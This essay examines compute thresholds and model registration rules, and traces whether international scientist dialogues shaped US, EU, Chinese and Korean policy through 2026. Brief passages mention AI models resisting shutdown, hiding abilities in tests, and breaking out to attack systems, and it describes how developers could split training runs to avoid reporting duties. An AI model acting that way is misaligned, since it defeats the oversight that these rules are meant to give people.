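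None of these rules counts the computation that a model uses to answer questions. A model can often do better by working through a problem at length or by making many attempts and picking the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more computation per answer than is usually efficient can make up for about 100 times less training. By that estimate, the small model, with about a ninetieth of the large model's training compute, might match it on some tasks. Few companies could afford this for millions of users, but it might be worthwhile for a criminal group with a single target or a developer that wanted its own model to do research.

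Splitting a training run between data centres doesn't remove the duty to report the model, because the total computation stays the same. It mainly helps a company avoid rules on large clusters and makes the run harder for outsiders to notice.

Splitting the training between companies is a more effective way to avoid the notice. Suppose one company trains a model with 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP and sells it to an unrelated company, which trains it further with 3 × 10^24. The total is 1.25 × 10^25, above the European threshold of 10^25. But the first company stayed below the threshold, and the buyer added less than a third of the original compute, so under the Commission's usual test it would not become the provider of a new model. Apparently neither company would have to send a notice. But if the buyer was acting on the first company's behalf, the Commission would treat all the training as part of one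 model.

### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler reply to such objections that a threshold is only a first filter, to be followed by tests. They also argue that evading a threshold is usually self-defeating, because a developer that cuts compute generally gets a weaker model. Distillation and longer answers weaken that argument, but both have drawbacks, and a developer that wants the best possible model will still usually want a large training run.

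The reply works well for harmless models above the threshold, since providers in the EU can contest the extra duties. It works less well for dangerous models below the threshold, which are not tested unless regulators find them some other way.

The filter also needs regular revision. Better algorithms and cheaper computing are reasons to move the threshold in opposite directions, and Heim and Koessler add that regulators should raise it if the models just above it turn out to be fairly safe. They suggest combining compute with other measures, such as the number of users, which would cover a small model that millions of people rely on.

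Kumar and Manning consider a threshold that moves with the largest training run so far. If it covered every model trained with at least a tenth of that run's compute, regulators would have about 15 new models a year through 2028, with a range of 6 to 35. The largest run that Epoch AI knew of in July 2026 was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which would put the threshold at about 5 × 10^25. That would include the large model and exclude the medium one. A moving threshold would keep the workload steady, but a model does not become safer because another company has trained a bigger one. Developers would also need to know the size of the largest run, which its owner may keep secret.

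Bertuzzi reported in April 2026 that the Commission had still not committed to changing its threshold, although experts and EU governments had urged it to. Much of the difficulty comes from using the same threshold for both the notice and the expensive safety duties. If the Commission lowered the threshold for the notice alone, regulators would learn about more models at little cost to developers. The Commission could then reserve the safety duties for models that seemed to need them.

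### What no authority collects

No rule now in force gives a government what the scientists asked for in Beijing, a record of every large training run in its territory. The revoked American order came closest. The EU's notice covers models that a company intends to sell, or to use internally in certain ways, and the other rules cover developers or finished models.

*What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (Belfield, 2025) lists what a company could tell a government before a run: the start and end dates, the expected compute and abilities, the data, the cluster's location and security, and who will test the model and for how long. The European notice requires only the compute estimate and the method behind it. Belfield argues that the rest would take little effort to provide, because companies already have it. The dates would be especially useful to government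 testers, who could have staff ready when training ended. Companies might object that dates and compute reveal their release plans and costs to competitors, but that is mainly an argument for keeping the notice confidential.

The rules also leave out other requests from the scientists. The Oxford signatories wanted copies and derivatives of powerful open models to be registered, but no authority does this. Nor does any authority routinely collect developers' predictions of how a model will behave before outsiders test it, although a company that contests a model's classification in the EU must forecast the model's abilities. The *Science* paper proposed registering datasets. EU providers must document their data and publish a summary, but they do not register the datasets. The scientists in Venice hoped governments would one day be able to declare their countries' large training runs to each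 other, and none of the rules requires this.

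## Did the dialogues originate these ideas or repeat them?

The dialogues did not originate the basic idea of registering AI models, which researchers and politicians had proposed before the scientists first met. They may have originated parts of it, such as a register of training runs above a compute threshold, or brought it to officials who would not otherwise have taken it up. The most likely example of such influence is one sentence that a Chinese standards committee published in September 2024, though it could plausibly have come from other sources.

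### Three hypotheses and four tests

In *Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination*, Peter Haas (1992) described networks of recognised experts who share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards of evidence and policy goals. He expected these networks to have most influence when officials are unsure what to do and the experts hold government posts or advise people who do. Consistent with this, his earlier research on Mediterranean pollution found that the countries where ecologists had gained most influence inside government became the strongest supporters of a joint clean-up plan.

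Emanuel Adler's *The Emergence of Cooperation* (1992) gives a similar account of nuclear arms control, in which the Pugwash conferences passed on ideas that others had already developed. American strategists and scientists worked out the main ideas in the late 1950s, and some of them took those ideas into the Kennedy administration. Meetings with Soviet scientists, including those at Pugwash, then helped spread the ideas to Moscow. One idea, that missile defences make both sides less safe, was unusual enough to trace. Soviet leaders at first saw nothing wrong with defending themselves, but in 1972 they signed a treaty that limited such defences.

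A register of AI models is a much less surprising idea. Governments already register cars, companies and chemicals, so two people could easily think of registering large models independently. Evidence that one proposal borrowed from another therefore has to come from the details.

| Hypothesis | Dates | Wording | People | Testimony |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The dialogues originated the idea | No earlier version; rules follow a statement | Rules contain details that first appeared in a statement | Signatories help to write the rules | Officials name a dialogue as their source |
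| They carried it between countries | Earlier versions in one country; rules in another follow a meeting | Details pass through a statement into another country's rules | Signatories advise the government that adopts the idea | Officials or their advisers recall learning of it through a dialogue |
| They repeated it | Earlier versions exist; rules appear with or without a meeting | Rules match the earlier texts or each other | Authors of earlier proposals sign the statements | Officials name other sources, or none |

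Testimony from an official who drafted a rule would be the strongest evidence, much stronger than testimony from the organisers of a meeting, because they have an interest in its success.

### What the dates rule out

| Date | Scientists and researchers | Governments and legislators |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March 2022 | | China's algorithm filing takes effect |
| March–September 2023 | Shavit's paper, the Carnegie registry essay, *Frontier AI Regulation* | European Parliament's position; Blumenthal–Hawley framework |
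| 18–20 October 2023 | Oxford meeting | China publishes its Global AI Governance Initiative |
| 24 October 2023 | First version of the paper by Bengio and others | |
| 30 October 2023 | | US order sets 10^26 |
| 31 October 2023 | Oxford statement | |
| 1–2 November 2023 | | Bletchley summit |
| December 2023 | | EU negotiators agree on 10^25 |
| March 2024 | Beijing dialogue | |
| May 2024 | *Science* version of the paper | First official US–China talks on AI |
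| 5–8 September 2024 | Venice dialogue | |
| 9 September 2024 | | China's AI Safety Governance Framework |
| December 2024 | | South Korea passes its AI Basic Act |
| July 2025 | Shanghai dialogue | |
| January 2026 | | South Korea's act takes effect |
| April 2026 | London dialogue | |
| September 2026 | | US and China agree on a channel for AI incidents |

China's filing system can't have come from the dialogues, because it is twenty months older than the first statement. The system could have influenced the dialogues, though. Shavit knew of it in March 2023, and the Chinese scientists at Oxford presumably did too. But the Oxford signatories wanted to register powerful models, while the Chinese system covers public services of any size, so they would have taken little more from it than the general idea of a government list.

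The American order and the Oxford statement came out a day apart, but the meeting had ended ten days before President Biden signed the order. Someone at the meeting could have passed the idea to the White House in that time, but this is unlikely because the order relies mainly on a compute threshold, which the scientists had not proposed. The 10^26 figure had already appeared in a footnote to *Frontier AI Regulation* in July, so that paper, or conversations around it, is a much more likely source.

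The scientists probably did not borrow from the order either. In the text that CHAI published, they wanted registration to give governments "critical and currently missing visibility into emerging risks". It would be odd to call that visibility "missing" the day after the United States had ordered companies to report planned training runs, so the scientists probably settled the wording earlier, most likely at the meeting.

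The scientists at the Oxford meeting had a different event in mind, the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. CHAI's press release begins by mentioning the summit, which opened the next day, and lists informing "intergovernmental processes" among the meeting's purposes. The governments at Bletchley, including those of the US and China, agreed that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm and that countries should cooperate on the risks, but their declaration did not call for registration. Diplomats usually settle most of such a text in advance, so a statement published the day before had little chance of changing it.

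The Oxford statement came about six weeks before negotiators agreed on the European threshold, early enough to have influenced it. The AI Act also defines systemic risk by a model's capabilities, as the Oxford signatories might have wanted. But the negotiators already had the Parliament's plan to register every foundation model, which they replaced with a notification requirement for the largest ones. They also set the new threshold as an amount of compute, which the Oxford text did not do.

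### South Korea's threshold

South Korea adopted a compute threshold without playing a leading part in the dialogues. None of the institutions on CHAI's list of Oxford signatories is Korean. The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. It requires developers of AI systems trained with more than a set amount of compute to assess and reduce risks throughout each system's life and to send the results to the science ministry. A presidential decree under the act set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP.

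That is the same figure as in Biden's order, which President Trump revoked a year before the Korean act took effect. California had also used it in the meantime. Korean officials seem more likely to have copied an American figure than to have reached it independently, although a round power of ten just above most existing models is an obvious choice. They also had other international contacts, since they co-hosted the second AI summit with Britain in Seoul in May 2024.

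Compute thresholds can spread between countries through published laws and ordinary government contacts, so a similar threshold in China would by itself be weak evidence that the dialogues had influence. The Korean case does not rule out such influence in China, where scientists had presented their statement directly to officials.

### The Chinese threshold clause

TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, released on 9 September 2024, includes a clause on registering AI systems above a threshold. The scientists had made a similar demand in Beijing six months earlier, so the idea had time to reach the committee.

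But the American order and the AI Act had also appeared by then. The Venice dialogue is an unlikely source, because it ended the day before the release and its statement sets no threshold for registration. The US Commerce Department's proposal for quarterly notices cannot be the source, because it came out two days after the framework.

The wording gives a mixed picture:

| Feature | Beijing statement | US order | EU AI Act | Chinese framework |
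| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Duty on large models | Registration | Reporting | Notification | Registration |
| Compute threshold | Yes, no figure | 10^26 | 10^25 | Yes, no figure |
| Capability | An alternative to compute | In the written definition | In the legal definition | "Reasoning", alongside computing |
| Training runs named | Yes | Yes | No; the duty attaches to models | No |
| Register of AI used in certain fields | No | No | Yes, for high-risk systems | Yes |

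The first two rows favour the Beijing statement as the source. The American and European texts include a figure that TC260's clause lacks, though the committee might well have left it out of a non-binding document even if it had copied one of them. But TC260 also omitted training runs, the most distinctive part of the Beijing demand. The second half of its clause, on systems that companies use in certain industries, has no parallel in the Beijing statement and resembles the EU's database of high-risk systems.

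The clause may also have a mostly Chinese origin. It appears under a heading about tiered management of AI by category, and the Global AI Governance Initiative already contained very similar language. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), MIRI's collection of official statements, dates the foreign ministry's text of that initiative to 20 October 2023. That was the last day of the Oxford meeting, so the initiative did not draw on the Oxford statement.

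In July 2024, the Communist Party's Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic and social policy for five years, adopted the goal of an AI safety supervision system. Singer and colleagues point out that the official explanation of this decision mentioned jobs, privacy and international norms, but not loss of control. Seven or eight weeks later, TC260 published its framework. TC260 is under the regulator that runs the filing system, so it could easily have proposed extending that system to large models, taking only the compute threshold from abroad.

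A direct link would require someone who worked on the framework to have attended the Beijing meeting or read its statement. Several attendees had the right connections, but no public account appears to link any of them to this clause. The Beijing statement may have made officials more receptive to a threshold, perhaps by showing that respected Chinese scientists supported one. The statement explains the clause itself about as well as the American and European laws do, and less well than domestic policy does.

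Later versions of the framework describe the dangers in terms closer to the scientists' own. The MIRI collection quotes version 3.0 (September 2026) on AI systems that improve themselves faster than people can control, and notes that this version lists deception and disobedience among the risks of AI models. The Beijing red lines also cover self-improvement and deception. But version 3.0 also discusses industry reports of models that resist shutdown or hide their abilities in tests, so the committee may have learned of these dangers from AI companies.

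MIRI, an American research group that campaigns for international limits on AI, doesn't quote a registration threshold, though it would have had good reason to present one as a promising sign. This is weak evidence that the new version contains no stronger threshold.

### A phrase that did travel

The clearest match in wording is the Oxford signatories' description of AI safety as "a global public good", which is unrelated to registration. In July 2024, several Chinese institutions published a working report with nearly the same phrase in its title, and the Venice dialogue used the phrase in the title of its statement two months later. According to Singer and colleagues, the lead drafter of the Chinese report was Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who had taken part in the Beijing dialogue and signed two of the first three statements.

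The phrase "global public good" quite likely passed between the dialogues and Chinese policy institutes, perhaps in both directions, since the dates, wording and people all fit. But economists have long applied the term to things like disease control, so Xue and colleagues could have found it elsewhere. The Chinese version of the Oxford statement does not use the term and describes AI safety as a common interest (共同利益).

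A phrase like this also spreads more easily than a legal duty, because a government can call AI safety a public good without asking companies for anything.

### What personal links can show

The strongest personal link between the dialogues and an earlier proposal is Gillian Hadfield, who co-wrote the Carnegie essay on national registries in July 2023, signed the Oxford statement that October and took part in the Beijing dialogue. With Hadfield present, the other scientists almost certainly knew of the idea. This doesn't establish who drafted the Oxford sentence, but it makes independent invention very unlikely.

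The Oxford list also includes Fynn Heide and Elizabeth Seger. Both were research scholars at the Centre for the Governance of AI, where Markus Anderljung, the lead author of *Frontier AI Regulation*, worked.

Some signatories had government experience. Ed Felten had been deputy chief technology officer in the Obama White House and in October 2023 sat on a federal board that oversees privacy in counter-terrorism work. Sana Khareghani had led the British government's Office for AI. They could have told the other signatories what officials were planning, or told officials what the scientists wanted. No published evidence shows that either did.

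Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who also co-wrote the registry essay, illustrates the limits of such links even better. After signing a later dialogue statement, Cuéllar was one of three leaders of the expert group whose 2025 report helped to shape California's law on frontier AI. Cuéllar was therefore in an ideal position to promote registration, but the law did not create a register. If it had, Cuéllar's role would have looked like strong evidence that the dialogues had influenced the law, though it might have been equally good evidence that the registry essay had.

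The connections on the Chinese side are closer to government. Singer and colleagues describe Xue Lan as an important outside adviser to the State Council. President Xi has written Andrew Yao a public letter praising his scientific work. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, leads Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy. Wei Kai works at CAICT, an institute under the industry ministry, and that ministry was one of the four agencies that issued the 2022 filing rules. Wei did not sign the Oxford statement, and the rules were two years old by the time of the next dialogue.

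Xue and Fu were also interested in AI safety well before the dialogues. In 2019 Fu led work on a set of principles that included keeping AI safe and controllable. In 2021 an advisory body that Xue chaired published ethical norms requiring that AI always remain under human control. So if either of them argued for stricter rules after 2023, the dialogues might have given them a specific proposal, but they already had the underlying concern.

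One meeting's influence would also be hard to separate from another's. Fu's centre has its own long-running dialogue with American think tanks. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who signed the Oxford statement, has addressed the UN Security Council on AI and sits on a national committee for AI governance. Organisers invite such people because they already have views and access to officials, so their presence at a meeting doesn't show that the meeting changed anything.

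Sebastian Hallensleben has chaired the committee that writes European technical standards to support the AI Act. He did not sign the Oxford statement, and the Act's negotiators had already chosen the 10^25 FLOP threshold before the next dialogue. Standards committees also have no power over a law's thresholds, since their job is to work out how companies can comply with it.

Haas's Mediterranean research suggests that governments with well-connected experts should have gone furthest in registering training runs, but the pattern is almost the reverse. China has the best-connected signatories but no compute-based duty. The United States acted before the first statement came out, and South Korea acted without prominent signatories. The scientists may still have had influence in China, because the government had other reasons to hold back, such as wanting faster economic growth. But their connections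 have not so far been enough to produce a rule.

### What others say about the dialogues' influence

The organisers' announcement of the Beijing dialogue, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, is the best-known evidence of an official response. It reports that senior Chinese officials were enthusiastic about the consensus statement when the scientists presented it on the second day. It doesn't name the officials or their ministries, so readers can't check whether they had any responsibility for AI rules. It describes a presentation on red lines and a discussion of international cooperation but doesn't mention registration or thresholds, so the officials may have liked the red lines without ever considering the register.

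*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU), claims more broadly that joint statements such as those from Oxford and Beijing "have informed subsequent official (Track 1) negotiations." This is the most direct claim of influence by an international body, and it would be important if the evidence supported it. The report also lists compute thresholds and model registration among the subjects that such dialogues have worked on.

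ITU's source for the claim is a study by Siddiqui, Loke and colleagues, *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance*. According to its summary, the study looked for subjects on which the two countries already have significant common ground, to make future talks more likely to succeed. Such a study can show that Chinese and American documents agree on a point, but not that a joint statement caused that agreement. None of the official agreements that ITU describes nearby involves registering models. They include British and American cooperation on testing models and a 2024 understanding that humans will control nuclear weapons.

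Brookings makes a more modest claim for its own dialogue with Tsinghua. It says participants could explore new issues before their governments had fully worked out their positions, and that such meetings help shape policy discussions. This is plausible, especially for a new technology, and matches Haas's expectation that experts matter most when officials are uncertain. But Brookings helps run the dialogue it praises, and that dialogue is separate from IDAIS.

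The best independent research is by Singer and colleagues, who conducted dozens of interviews and read hundreds of Chinese articles and party documents. They trace how Chinese experts came to set up the CnAISDA network, and conclude that ideas about AI safety can spread between political systems without a treaty or formal institution. Their work is good evidence for the second hypothesis, but it is mostly about an organisation and a set of worries.

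The Oxford statement is only one event in that history. Singer and colleagues give more weight to the Bletchley summit, where Britain and the United States announced their own safety institutes, and they also mention an international letter on the risk of human extinction. They suspect that the Chinese government supported CnAISDA mainly to gain a voice abroad. CnAISDA had changed little within China when they wrote.

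The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026) is more sceptical about contacts between the two countries in general. Published shortly before the September 2026 summit, it advises readers to expect little on AI because recent engagement had produced mostly frustration, but says talks could still lay the groundwork for later coordination. If so, the dialogues' influence might take years to appear, as happened in arms control, where more than a decade passed between the first American proposals and the 1972 treaty.

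### What the two governments took up

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, two months after the Beijing dialogue. According to Carnegie Endowment (2026), the American side brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while China sent foreign policy experts who wanted relief from export controls. Chinese scientists had already shown at the Beijing dialogue that they were willing to discuss those risks in detail.

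As Xiao (2026) pointed out in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, more than two years then passed without another official round. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed a new dialogue in Beijing in May 2026 and agreed on one in Washington that September. They also agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official announcements side by side. They are almost identical, except that the White House writes "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, where the Chinese text has "AI". Neither quoted passage mentions registration, compute or training runs.

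The announcements left the channel largely undefined. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) noted that it was unclear how serious an incident would have to be for the channel to apply and what each side would tell the other. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs at the summit, though analysts valued the new working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating.

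Recent events explain the channel better than the Oxford statement does. During the summer, OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, and the German Marshall Fund lists similar breakouts by models from Google and the Chinese company Moonshot, so both governments had recent examples from their own companies. The Oxford signatories had also wanted governments to track AI incidents, but only within each country, and their request didn't involve warning a rival.

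In October, the Chinese state media account 玉渊谭天 published *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, an article on what people close to China's negotiators expected from the next round of US–China talks. According to the article, the two sides could discuss how to classify AI risks, including which behaviour counts as a serious loss of control. They could also agree on which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what should happen if a country failed to report one. The scientists' registration proposals leave almost the same questions open. One interviewee was a central participant in US–China Track II dialogues, though the article doesn't identify which ones. This shows that people from such meetings are heard in state media.

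The American agenda came closer to registration. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two countries to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The scientists in London had called for such tests seven months earlier, but by June the United States had its own voluntary arrangement for early access to models, so Bessent could have raised the subject without the London statement. A week after his speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that no public statement identified who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert.

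Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards Bessent emphasised their agreement that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That agreement extends the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons and does not concern model registration. As of early December, no public account of the talks appears to mention giving notice of training runs.

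Chip controls may be one reason. Bessent said after the meeting that Nvidia's H200 was still the best chip China could buy under licence, and that Washington was restricting Chinese companies' access to chips in overseas data centres. If China declared a three-month training run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP, American officials could work out that it had used the equivalent of roughly 100,000 H100 chips, and would want to know where they came from. In an incident alert, a government could report that a model had escaped and what it was attacking without disclosing how much compute had gone into it.

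Even an incident channel depends on each country's own rules, because a government can warn another only about incidents it knows about. Manoj Harjani, a Singapore researcher whom Lim and Kok interviewed, saw the lack of private-sector involvement as a major gap. In the United States, developers must report serious incidents to California and, from January 2027, to New York, but no general federal law requires them to tell the officials who would use the channel. Previous hotlines between the United States and China have a poor record. In 1999, after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts.

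Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Fu Ying's centre, was more hopeful. Sun argued that both sides could set up a channel for alerts before they trust each other, as long as they recognise a shared weakness. Declarations of training runs would need more trust, or the verification methods that the Venice signatories hoped researchers would develop, because a country could leave a run out.

In an opinion article for the Chinese magazine Caixin on 24 November, Gilad Abiri argued that incident alerts help only after something has gone wrong, and that the talks should next cover what developers must do before they release a powerful system. That would bring the talks closer to the London statement than to the Beijing one, because the duties would apply before release and not necessarily before training. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they still have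 tariff cuts and a trade truce to settle.
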